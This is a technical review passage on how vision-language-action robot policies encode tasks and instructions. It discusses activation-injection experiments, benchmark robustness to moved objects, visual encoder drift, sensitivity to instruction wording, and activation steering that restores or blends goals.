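$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)},$$

and let the rest of the network continue from there.

For π0.5, the main experiment overwrites the outputs of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, counting from 0) at all 50 positions in the action chunk. If task B lasts longer than the recording, which happened in fewer than 5% of episodes, the policy continues without the edit.

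### The override rate

To decide which task the arm is following, Grant and colleagues compare its action under injection, $a_t^{\text{inj}}$, with the action recorded in task A and with the action from an unedited rollout of task B:

$$\Delta_t = \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}\big) - \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their size. A positive $\Delta_t$ means that the action is closer to task A. The override rate is the share of positive cases after leaving out near-ties:

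$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > \tau \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > \tau\big], \qquad \tau = 0.05.$$

If task A's action is $(1, 0)$, task B's is $(0, 1)$ and the injected policy outputs $(0.8, 0.6)$, the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so $\Delta_t = 0.2$ and the case counts for A. If four of ten cases are above 0.05, one is below −0.05 and five are near-ties, the override rate excludes the near-ties and is 4 out of 5, or 80%. If only one of the near-ties is positive, the rate over all ten cases is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

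The formula refers to steps, but the published confidence intervals match a count of whole episodes, so each episode probably received a single score.

### Results in simulation

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Override rate | Rate including ties | Success on task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
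| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 (by gripper velocity) | 0.0 |

The headline number is as clear as it looks only for π0.5. Ties make up 60% of the X-VLA data, and almost none of them lean towards task A. X-VLA's rate including ties is 52.8% with a measure based on the gripper's velocity.

For GR00T, the figure drops from 57.0% to 6.7% when it is calculated with the velocity measure on 180 of the 270 episodes. Ties account for only 5.6% of the cases, so they are not the main reason for the drop. By the velocity measure, the arm rarely followed task A, but it never completed task B either. The 57.0% figure also varies widely by suite, from 85.6% on Goal to 33.3% on Long.

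SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments. Injecting activations into the action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting them into the backbone gave 25.6%. The 99.6% for π0.5 comes from the expert alone, so the fair comparison is with 78.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which the expert attends to the backbone only at every other layer. But the edit was also weaker, because in SmolVLA they overwrote only the feed-forward output, as they did with the autoencoders.

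Of the 1,968 episodes behind the π0.5 result, 1,614 appear to come from the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene, so the objects are in the same places during task A and task B. A robot that had received the goal "put the bowl on the stove" would take much the same path as one that had received a list of coordinates, so we can't determine from these episodes which of the two the robot received.

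Grant and colleagues also compared whole paths with dynamic time warping, which measures how far apart two paths are after stretching them to match in time. The injected path was closer to task A's in 90.7% of episodes on Goal and 86.4% on Spatial, but in only 45.8% of 24 episodes on Long. They attribute the Long result to injected rollouts that ended early, which makes the shorter path seem closer.

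In another test with the recorded steps in random order, 87.0% of episodes still counted as following task A, compared with 100% in the original order. Since a robot that performs a task's steps in random order is not doing the task, the override rate mostly measures whether the arm heads in the same general direction as in task A.

### Random directions

Any large enough disturbance might push a policy into some familiar movement. To test this, Grant and colleagues replaced the recorded activation at the same two layers with a random vector of the same length. Over 50 episodes, the arm's actions were closer to task A's half the time, as expected by chance. In a second test with 200 episodes, the figure was 45.5%.

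Success on task B fell from 95% to 30% on the Goal suite and from 92% to 0% on Object. Random vectors of the same size also disrupt the policy but don't make it follow task A, so the redirection depends on what the recorded activations contain.

ACT, a small model that takes no instruction, can't serve as another control. Its override rate is 0%, but the injection had no effect at the point where the researchers applied it. The actions were bit-for-bit identical with and without the injection.

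### Trials on a UR10e arm

For the physical test, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e arm. Without any edit, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts. They then used two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, and injected the activations from one while the instruction named the other. The table shows in how many rollouts the arm did the injected task.

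| Condition | Block stacking injected | Plush toy injected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In all the plush-toy rollouts, the arm started by reaching for the toy. The eight failures came after it missed the grasp, which is harder on a soft object.

The researchers then moved the object from task A by 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the activations recorded before the move. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. During injection, even a displacement of about a centimetre made the grasp fail.

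Unlike the Goal episodes, these trials separate the object from its old position. Grant and colleagues present them as confirming that the program is tied to coordinates.

### How close this comes to playing back recorded actions

After layer 17, the expert only rescales the activation and converts it into a velocity for the action chunk. Overwriting layer 17 at every position therefore fixes the velocity completely. The live camera images, the instruction and the arm's joint angles no longer affect it. (Overwriting layer 16 as well makes no difference at full strength, because its output only feeds layer 17.)

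In flow matching, the finished chunk is the starting noise plus the sum of ten small velocity steps. In the recorded episode,

$$a_A = \epsilon_A + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \delta\, v_k.$$

The injected episode uses the same velocities but starts from its own noise $\epsilon_B$, so it produces

$$a_{\text{inj}} = \epsilon_B + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \delta\, v_k = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A).$$

In the earlier flow-matching example, the noise was −0.4, the movement was 0.6 and the velocity steps added up to 1.0. The injected policy outputs 1.3 when it starts from a noise of 0.3, and exactly 0.6 when it starts from −0.4 again.

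Grant and colleagues give this formula in an appendix and confirm it. When they reused the recorded noise, the injected action matched the recorded one exactly. With two fresh draws, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, while the action had a length of 1.03. They did not match the noise in the main simulations, but they had to on the UR10e because mismatched noise weakened the override and disturbed the gripper.

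The physical trials were therefore very close to playing back a recording of the arm's commands. A recording of a robot reaching for a block will send the arm to the block's old position, however the robot originally found the block. A policy that locates objects perfectly from the camera might compute "move 30 centimetres left", and its last layer would hold that movement. Injecting that activation later would move the arm 30 centimetres left even if the block were now on the right, so this policy would also go to the old position in 50 of 50 trials.

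The random controls don't help with this problem, since playing back task A's commands would also produce task A more often than playing back random commands. A useful baseline would be to send the recorded commands straight to the arm without running the network. If the results matched, we would have learned nothing from the injection about how the policy chooses its actions.

Another result is direct evidence against the broader conclusion. Without injection, and with the instruction for task A, the same UR10e policy reached the displaced object, so the unedited policy did use the camera to find the object, at least over 10 to 15 centimetres. Grant and colleagues accept that the locking "belongs to the injected program". However, the broader conclusion has some support, because the policy went on to perform fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions after the injected sequence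 ended.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations and got an override in all 54 episodes each time. They infer that a lack of demonstrations does not explain the binding. But by the same arithmetic, an edit that fixes the velocity should make the arm repeat task A however many demonstrations the policy has learned from, so the test could hardly have come out differently.

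### Partial strength and earlier layers

An edit that leaves some of the live computation in place would be more informative. On the Goal suite, Grant and colleagues blended the two activations at layers 16 and 17,

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\, h_A,$$

and ran 35 episodes at each strength. At half strength, the arm followed task A in 34 of them.

Even when $\alpha = 0.5$ weights the recording and the live computation equally in each blend, the recording's overall share is larger because the blending is repeated. The blended output of layer 16 is the input to layer 17, and the researchers blend layer 17's output again. If layer 17 passed its input on largely unchanged, the live share after both edits would be $(1-\alpha)^2$, which is 25% live and 75% recorded at $\alpha = 0.5$.

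| α | Approximate recorded share | Episodes following task A | Episodes completing task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 94% | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 1 | 100% | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

The arm switches to task A when the share of recorded activations is somewhere between 44% and 75%, as it would if the two movements were simply averaged. Grant and colleagues also interpret the result as a gradual bias rather than a program that switches on.

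The actions resembled task A's more closely at half strength than at full strength, with average cosine similarities of 0.71 and 0.55. The unmatched noise probably explains this, because the network can't correct for its own starting noise at full strength but can still correct for some of it when the activation is partly live.

Injecting into an early layer of the expert would test the original question better, because later layers could still attend to the live images through the backbone. If the arm then went to a displaced object, the early activation would carry something more like a goal, whereas movement to the old position would mean the path was already set by that layer. Grant and colleagues report no such trial. For injection at layer 16 alone, they give a success rate on task B (1.3% on Goal) but not the arm's path.

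The OpenVLA-OFT experiments included injection into earlier layers. Each pair of tasks had six episodes, one each for injection at layer 0, 8, 16, 24, the last layer, and all layers, but the published rates pool the six. OpenVLA-OFT processes images, instruction and actions in a single stack of layers. Overwriting a layer at every position therefore replaces the information from the live images along with everything else, and because the model uses no random noise, the output should be the recorded action. When the two sequences differ in length, the method overwrites only the action positions, so some live information remains. That may be why task B still succeeded in 19.7% of the Object episodes.

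### Coordinate frames and unfamiliar activations

Grant and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their simulations whether a policy uses absolute workspace coordinates or coordinates relative to the scene. A policy that stored the cup's position as "20 centimetres from the edge of the table" would behave the same as one that stored absolute coordinates, as long as the table didn't move. Moving and rotating the whole simulated world together would show which kind the policy uses, but they did not try it.

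Alternatively, the policy may store no positions at this stage. In simulation, π0.5 outputs displacements, and the same displacements from the same starting point always lead to the same place. Starting the arm ten centimetres to one side would show whether the injected path ends at the recorded position or ten centimetres away from it.

The other caveat is that the injected activations were mostly off-distribution. The researchers fitted a distribution to natural activations from six Goal tasks, then injected recordings from the other four. They measured how far activations were from the average using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the typical spread in each direction. At layer 16, the distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for natural ones, and only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range of 95% of the natural ones. When the fit included the recorded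 tasks, the distance fell to 32.9 for injected activations and rose to 20.0 for natural ones.

Grant and colleagues reply convincingly that random vectors are at least as far from the natural range and don't redirect the arm, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the override. Unfamiliar activations are also much less of a concern in these last layers than in early ones, because so little of the network remains for them to disrupt.

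### Injecting into the expert or the backbone

Injecting another task's activations into the action expert sends the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone mostly makes the arm stall until time runs out. The evidence is clearest in SmolVLA, where the override rate is 78.6% for the expert and 25.6% for the backbone. Grant and colleagues report the same tendency in π0.5 and GR00T. They conclude that the backbone selects the goal and the expert turns it into a movement at particular coordinates.

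Linear probes give this some support. In SmolVLA, a probe on the expert's activations recovered 58% as much about the robot's state as a probe given the true state, while a probe on the backbone's recovered 13%. The researchers also restored a missing goal by editing the backbone at the instruction positions, which is more direct evidence about the backbone than the stalling is.

Conflicting inputs could explain the stalling more simply than a lost goal. In SmolVLA, the edit replaces only the feed-forward output, so the backbone passes the expert a mixture of the recorded episode and the live one. The recorded part may describe a gripper already above the cup, while the live part describes an arm that has barely left its starting position, a combination the policy was not trained on.

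SmolVLA's expert result is in one way better evidence than π0.5's, because the partial edit still let the network respond somewhat to the scene. On LIBERO, the arm usually followed the recording anyway. But on MetaWorld, injection redirected SmolVLA in only 12.4% of cases, and the model mostly continued its current task.

Grant and colleagues use this contrast to diagnose failures. They suspect the expert when the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, and the backbone when it makes no committed movement. This rule is risky outside these experiments, because a backbone that got a cup's position wrong would also produce a confident movement to the wrong place.

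### What happens when someone moves the object

An easier way to test whether policies memorise positions is to move the objects and leave the network alone. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Ordinary LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only by very small shifts, so a policy can score well without locating anything.

When the target object was moved, the arm headed for its original position. When a bottle of salad dressing was removed, the robot grasped at the air where it usually stood, and when a can of soup was put in its place, the robot took the soup. The first case is the most informative because the right object was still visible elsewhere, whereas in the other two it was absent.

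OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 continued to succeed until roughly 0.4. Zhou and colleagues don't define the unit. If their plot uses metres, as LIBERO's simulator does, 0.2 means 20 centimetres, which would be much more than the "few centimetres" Grant and colleagues mention when they describe this brittleness. On the benchmark's position changes for the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two models never did. Grant and colleagues quote success rates of 8 to 38% for π0.5 under the benchmark's position changes across all four suites.

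The effects were milder on a second benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which changes seven aspects of the task, including the layout of the objects. Layout changes reduced success from 97.1% to 77.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94.2% to 70.4% for π0. Some of these changes added objects to the scene and others moved the target. For π0 and four other models, adding objects reduced success only a little, while moving the target reduced it a lot. Fei and colleagues call this positional bias, but they also changed the target's orientation when they moved it, so some failures may come from an unfamiliar grasp rather than a memorised location.

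Grant and colleagues did not test π0.5, but *ΔWAM* (2026) lists newer scores on the same benchmark. The table shows these scores beside Grant and colleagues' override rates, all as percentages. The checkpoints may differ between the two papers.

| Policy | Override rate | Success, original | Success, changed layout | Success, changed arm position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 77.5 |
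| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 97.6 | 68.7 | 21.7 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 98.1 | 71.8 | 89.7 |

π0.5 did not collapse when the layout changed. Even if half of the layout tests only added objects and cost it nothing, its success with moved targets would still be about 75%. The contrast with LIBERO-PRO probably reflects how far each benchmark moves things, though nobody has compared the two at matched distances.

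The table shows no tendency for policies with high override rates to be brittle. There should be one if the override rate measured how strongly a policy depends on memorised coordinates. X-VLA has the highest override rate, yet it is the most robust to a change in the arm's starting position, which would ruin a memorised sequence of displacements. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but they don't support the claim that injection explains the benchmark failures.

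Some failures without edited activations depend on the starting layout. On one task in the Long suite, π0.5 failed from 25 consecutive layouts but succeeded from 23 and 20 layouts in the two neighbouring ranges of 25. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed from all 25, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 23. Grant and colleagues treat this as a sign of coordinate binding. It is certainly a local weakness, but it could equally come from an object that is hard to see or grasp in those layouts.

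### Drift in the visual encoder

A policy might go to the wrong place because its vision has deteriorated rather than because it has memorised movements. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation in *Breaking Lock-In* for policies fine-tuned on very little data. They trained π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task. During such training, the visual encoder can drift from its pretrained weights and become worse at telling objects and places apart. The later parts of the network then can't recover the lost information.

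Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual imitation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\, \lVert \theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2.$$

$\theta_v$ is the encoder's current weights and $\theta_v^{\text{pre}}$ is its weights before fine-tuning. The penalty lets the encoder adapt but discourages large changes. The method combines this penalty with prompt guidance, which compares the movements the policy predicts under the new and the trained instruction and amplifies the difference. The table gives successful trials. The last two columns pool tasks in which the new instruction named a different object or a different place.

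| Encoder during fine-tuning | Moka pot moved | Plate moved | New object named | New place named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free to change, with guidance | 4/20 | 9/20 | 18/60 | 0/80 |
| Frozen, with guidance | 7/20 | 13/20 | 43/60 | 25/80 |
| Penalised, with guidance | 16/20 | 15/20 | 55/60 | 51/80 |
| Penalised, no guidance | 16/20 | 16/20 | 50/60 | 0/80 |

A fixed set of memorised coordinates in the action expert would not explain the large improvement with the moved moka pot. The same expert, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, reached the new position far more often when the encoder stayed close to its original state. The improvement with the moved plate is smaller and, with 20 trials, could be due to chance.

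Drift can't explain all of the failures. A frozen encoder doesn't drift, but the policy with one still failed in 13 of 20 trials with the moved pot. Freezing also prevents useful adaptation to a new scene, which may account for some of those failures. When the instruction named a new place, the penalty alone never helped, and the policy kept going to the trained side until Huang and colleagues added guidance. This suggests a bias in how the policy generates movements.

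*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a case in which drift is unlikely. Its model, w²VLA, resembles a baseline that joins a frozen backbone to a small action expert. Layout changes in LIBERO-Plus still reduced its success rate by 21.3 percentage points, to 67.3%. The paper attributes the drop to the expert's limited ability to adapt its path to new object positions.

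Grant and colleagues reject the drift explanation because their probes decoded the relevant information from late layers with over 99% accuracy, and they conclude that the fault must lie in the action pathway. But those probes decoded the type of instruction the policy had received, not the positions of objects, which are what a drifting encoder would lose.

Probing the encoder's output for the object's position could distinguish between the two explanations for a given failure. Suppose someone moves a cup and the arm goes to the old place. If the probe gives the cup's new position, the fault lies later in the network. If it gives the old position or an inaccurate one, the encoder is a likely cause. Neither group reports this test.

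## How the instruction selects the task, and edits that change the selection

When a table holds several objects, the policy needs the instruction to determine which one the user wants. A VLA can encode its instruction accurately and still not follow it. Grant and colleagues tested for this by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

### Empty and negated instructions

The table gives success rates in percent, first with the correct instruction and then with an empty one. A dash means no result.

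| Model | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 86.4 → 56.6 | 92.6 → 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 → 96.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 | – | 98.0 → 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100 → 60.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 | 87.6 → 28.0 | 94.0 → 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 → 70.0 | – | 83.0 → 67.0 | 97.0 → 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – | – |

Every model with results on several suites lost the most on Goal. The rates for π0.5 and SmolVLA come from 500 rollouts per suite, but all 50 rollouts of a task started from the same layout, so each rate covers only ten scenes.

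Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do a task. It did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%), compared with 26 of 30 under the normal instruction. They conclude that the policy does not follow the meaning of instructions. It may still use the words. "Do not pick up the bowl" contains every word of "pick up the bowl", so a policy that only matches familiar words would do the same thing in both cases. Robot demonstrations also rarely include examples of leaving an object alone.

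Linear probes on the late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every model, so information about the prompt does reach those layers. However, this is an easy test, because an empty prompt has no words and a negated one contains "not". A probe can tell them apart without any information about which object the user named.

In another test, Grant and colleagues swapped the object name in the instruction and found no significant effect on where the gripper ended up. They infer that π0.5 needs an object name to start a task but doesn't use it to determine where the gripper goes. The final position is a poor measure of this, because every Object task ends at the basket and every Spatial task ends at the plate, so the gripper would finish in the same place whichever object it had picked up. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene and π0.5 succeeds over 90% of the time,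 which it couldn't do without using some of the words in the instruction.

### Scenes that identify the task

*LangForce* (2026) gives the clearest explanation for the differences between suites. It compares a model trained with instructions to one trained on images alone. The image-only model came close to the other on three suites, succeeding on 99.6% of Object rollouts (against 98.8% with instructions), 90.2% of Spatial (against 97.8%) and 86.0% of Long (against 92.0%). On Goal it succeeded on 9.8%, against 97.4%. Each scene in the first three suites belongs to a single task, but without an instruction a policy has to guess among Goal's ten tasks and will be right about one time in ten.

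This explains why performance drops most on Goal, but not why π0.5 fell to 31.6% on Object and SmolVLA to zero, since the images in Object contain enough information for near-perfect success. The empty prompt must therefore do more than remove information, probably because these policies always had an instruction during training and an empty one is unfamiliar input.

Giving the policy another task's instruction avoids that problem. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports such a test on six pairs of Object tasks in which the scene contained everything the wrong instruction mentioned. OpenVLA-OFT still completed the scene's original task 96.0% of the time, while the original OpenVLA did so 2.0% of the time. The two models share a backbone, so the backbone alone can't explain why OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction. OpenVLA's low rate shows that the wrong instruction affected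 it, but not that the robot carried out that instruction.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) calls this reliance on the scene a vision shortcut. Training rewards a policy for matching the demonstrated movement, and if the image is enough to predict that movement, nothing pushes the policy to use the words. The proposed remedy runs a second branch of the policy that receives no instruction, and amplifies the difference between the two branches. In the usual form of such guidance, the robot executes

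$$a = a_{\text{none}} + g\,\big(a_{\text{instruction}} - a_{\text{none}}\big), \qquad g > 1.$$

If the branch without an instruction outputs 4 centimetres left and the branch with one outputs 2 centimetres left, then $g = 1.5$ gives 1 centimetre left. The prompt guidance that Huang and colleagues used on π0.5 works similarly but contrasts the new instruction with the trained one.

### One word can decide whether the robot succeeds

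π0.5 is very sensitive to the wording of its instruction, which shows that it doesn't ignore the instruction. Watts and Cui (*Rephrase Before You Act*, October 2026) reported that π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Ordinary wording can do worse than unusual wording. In another comparison, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 56 points for π0.5 and 19 points for π0, and writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised π0's success by 44 points.

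They compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5, with 50 rollouts per phrase. On tasks from the fine-tuning data, 44% of pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points. On new tasks, 5% did, about what chance would produce at their threshold. A language model had proposed the pairs as likely to differ, so the 44% doesn't estimate how often ordinary rewordings differ, but a gap between 100% and 2% is still too large to be due to chance.

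Deliberately convoluted phrasing followed the same pattern, lowering success from 97% to 47% on fine-tuned tasks but only from 52% to 48% on new ones. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only where it has been trained to.

Their remedy leaves the policy unchanged. They measure success on many phrasings of some tasks, have a large language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, and use a second model to rewrite each instruction once before the robot moves. One rule is to keep "plate" and never write "dish". For π0.5, the rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on fine-tuned tasks and made no difference on new ones. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 points on phrases that used those words, but only about 9 of the 200 test phrases did.

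On π0, the rules improved success by 16 to 27% in relative terms, or roughly 4 to 7 percentage points over the 23 to 26% success rate without them. Some of this gain came from rewriting the instruction, even without specific rules. Compared with a rewriter that had no specific rules, the relative gain was 5 to 29%.

The policy still performs the task when the instruction contains "do not", but it fails when "hot plate" replaces "stove". Both results make sense if the policy uses a few familiar words to choose among the tasks it has learned. A negated instruction still contains those words, whereas "switch on the hot plate" is missing "stove". The pretrained backbone presumably encodes some similarity between a hot plate and a stove, but the policy evidently makes little use of it.

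### Blending two instructions inside π0

If the instruction's activations select a learned task, combining the activations for two tasks might combine the tasks. Li (2025) tried this on π0 in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, steering with the activations of whole instructions rather than with individual features. The paper first appeared in May 2025, a few months before Häon and colleagues' neuron edits.

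For each task, Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations and recorded the activations at the instruction's token positions in every layer. Li then averaged them over all time steps to get a "text latent" $T$, with one vector for each layer and position. To check that $T$ contains the task, Li replaced the instruction with spaces and added $T$ back to the activations. Success rose from 28% to 94% on Object, from 16% to 82% on Goal and from 23% to 81% on Spatial.

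Li then built 20 new tasks from pieces of old ones. For example, π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, and the new task was to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. Given the new instruction, π0 usually failed. The edit starts with the first task's text latent, $T_1$, and moves gradually to the second's, $T_2$. Li's formula simplifies to

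$$h_i' = h_i + (1 - 2\alpha)\,(T_1 - T_2), \qquad \alpha = i/\lambda,$$

where $i$ is the time step and $\lambda$ is the length of the transition. If $\lambda = 100$, the edit adds the full difference $T_1 - T_2$ at the start and half of it at step 25. At step 50 it adds nothing, and by step 100 it adds $T_2 - T_1$. The new instruction stays in the prompt throughout.

| Method on the 20 new tasks | Success (%) |
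| --- | --- |
| New instruction, no edit | 9 |
| First task's instruction, then the second's | 69 |
| New instruction, blended text latents | 83 |
| Blank instruction, blended text latents | 25 |

The jump from 9% to 83% shows that π0 can already perform the movements but fails to combine them by itself. But switching from one ordinary instruction to another halfway through achieves 60 points of that 74-point gain without access to the network's internals. The blended latents achieve much less with a blank prompt, so the edit depends on the new instruction remaining in the prompt.

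A person also has to choose the two source tasks and the timing. Li set $\lambda$ to the average length of a LIBERO rollout, but shortened it to 14 steps for one task where the bottle stood close to the bowl. Li ran each task ten times, all in simulation. On π0-FAST, the edited model tended towards the right behaviour, but its outputs often could not be decoded into movements.

Li also converted the text latents back into prompts by finding the nearest vocabulary entry at each position. Prompts from the third layer for the Spatial suite are mostly unreadable strings with an occasional word such as "black" or "stove". π0 succeeded 68% of the time with these prompts, compared with 23% with blanks. This fits the idea that a few key words account for much of a prompt's effect. Li points out that someone could use such prompts to give a robot instructions that people can't read.

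### Object names that stand for places

The new tasks may combine places rather than objects. In one, orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been during training, and the bottle was visible elsewhere. Li used the text latent and word embeddings for picking up the wine bottle, and the arm went to the bottle's old position and took the juice. The robot succeeded 85% of the time on four tasks of this kind. Li concludes that "cream cheese" effectively means whatever is at the cream cheese's training position.

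A second test used the Object suite, where the target is in the centre of the scene in five tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. Li used one instruction for all the centre tasks and another for all the corner tasks, so the instruction named the wrong object in most tasks. Four VLAs still succeeded 86 to 99% of the time. When Li moved the targets elsewhere, all four failed every time. This is weak evidence that OpenVLA-OFT treats object names as locations, because it also succeeds on Object with no instruction. The evidence is better for π0, which needs an instruction there. However, any familiar instruction might have been enough for π0 to succeed, and giving it a corner instruction in a centre scene would test that.

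*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the general problem as an instruction shortcut, in which the instruction triggers a reach that overrides what the policy sees. This shortcut is roughly the reverse of the vision shortcut, and one policy could have both.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found some evidence against purely memorised places. They painted the target object out of the camera images with background colour but left the real object where it was, so a policy that went to a memorised position would still find it. On Object, π0.5's success rate fell from 95.6% to 13.0%, so it needed to see the target. X-VLA's fell only from 98.6% to 94.2%, as expected of a policy that can reach the usual position without seeing the object. However, painting out only the gripper reduced π0.5's success rate to 3.2%, so some of its loss may come from unnatural images or from difficulty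 in lining up the grasp.

### Restoring a goal without an instruction

Li used text latents to restore a task in one model. Grant and colleagues tried something similar on five models, with controls. They replaced the instruction with filler words of the same token length, then edited the backbone's activations at one layer to see whether the robot would do a chosen task. For most models they used the Goal suite, where the scene allows ten tasks and the filler doesn't favour the chosen one.

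They tried three kinds of edit. A patch replaces the activations at the instruction positions with their averages under the true instruction. The per-position gap adds the average difference between the true instruction and the filler, separately at each position. The third edit averages that difference over all $P$ positions to get a single direction,

$$d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big(\bar h_p^{\text{true}} - \bar h_p^{\text{filler}}\big), \qquad h_p' = h_p + \rho\,\lVert h_p\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

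where $\rho$ sets the strength relative to the activation's own length. The table gives the number of rollouts in which the robot did the chosen task.

| Model | True instruction | Filler, no edit | Patch | Per-position gap | Single direction | Random, same size | Another task's edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 139/150 | 12/150 | 137/150 | – | 113/150 | 6/150 | 2/150 |
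| SmolVLA | 46/50 | 0/50 | 44/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 0/150 | 1/150 |
| X-VLA | 86/90 | 2/90 | – | 50/90 | – | 3/90 | 0/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91/100 | 3/100 | – | 93/100 | – | 10/100 | 0/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 30/30 | 6/30 | – | 8/30 | – | 6/30 | 0/30 |

Editing one layer fully or partly restored the goal on four of the five architectures, while neither control did. The single-direction result for π0.5 is strong evidence that the edit selects among goals, since the model performed different tasks with the same scene and filler depending on which direction the researchers added. A direction built from 32 sparse autoencoder features worked almost as well as the full direction at the same layer, succeeding in 64 of 150 rollouts, compared with 74 for the full direction.

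SmolVLA needed a different edit at each position. Suppose the gap is $(2, 0)$ at the first position and $(-2, 1)$ at the second. The average gap is $(0, 0.5)$, so the larger component of each gap cancels out. Cancellation like this would explain why the averaged direction didn't work on SmolVLA at any strength. In X-VLA, the instruction spreads into the image positions, so the edit had to cover those too.

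The failure on OpenVLA-OFT is not conclusive, because Grant and colleagues report results from only two layers, 4 and 12, with three rollouts per task. On π0.5, their first attempts, at layers 9 and 13, also failed, and they succeeded only after trying layers 2 and 5. An earlier layer might work on OpenVLA-OFT too.

These edits come from rollouts with the true instruction in the same scene. The patch in particular is close to supplying that instruction after the first few layers have processed it. The edits also replace a missing instruction, and Grant and colleagues did not test whether they can override a competing one. Steering object choice with the features of Swann and colleagues has the same limitation. But unlike injection into the last layers of the action expert, the backbone edit still lets the movement depend on the live images. Moving the object before applying the edit would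 show whether the restored goal is an object or a place.

The expert's last layer also contains information about the goal, but that information doesn't seem to determine which task the robot does. Grant and colleagues used π0.5's activations in that layer to identify, with 71.9% accuracy, which of four Goal tasks the robot was doing. They then replaced the values of the 20 most informative of the layer's 1,024 coordinates with those from another task. The robot still completed its original task every time on three of five task pairs, and 67% of the time on a fourth.

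### The route from the words to the movement

Shi and colleagues blocked attention between parts of the input to trace how the instruction reaches the action expert. Setting the attention score between two positions to minus infinity makes the attention weight zero, so no information passes directly between them. The table shows π0.5's success rate in percent over 200 rollouts per suite.

| Blocked connection | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
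| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Expert to text | 96.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 39.0 |
| Between image and text in the backbone | 11.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Expert to images | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Goal results are the most informative because the robot can't do those tasks without the instruction. Blocking the expert's attention to the text left success unchanged, but blocking attention between image and text in the backbone reduced it to 11.5%, close to the one-in-ten rate expected from guessing, even though the expert could still attend to the text directly. The instruction must therefore reach the expert mainly through the image positions, which receive it inside the backbone.

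Shi and colleagues conclude that this route limits the role of language in π0.5. The Goal results suggest instead that language is essential there but that its information passes through the image positions. This would also explain why Grant and colleagues could restore a goal by editing π0.5's instruction positions at layers 2 and 5 but not at layers 9 and 13. By the later layers, the image positions may already have received the goal information.

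On Long, blocking the text lowered success to 39.0%, but the instruction's words account for little of this drop. Blocking only those words left success at 86.0%, while blocking only the start marker and the newline lowered it to 57.5%. These two tokens carry no task information of their own, so the policy may use their positions to store something else.

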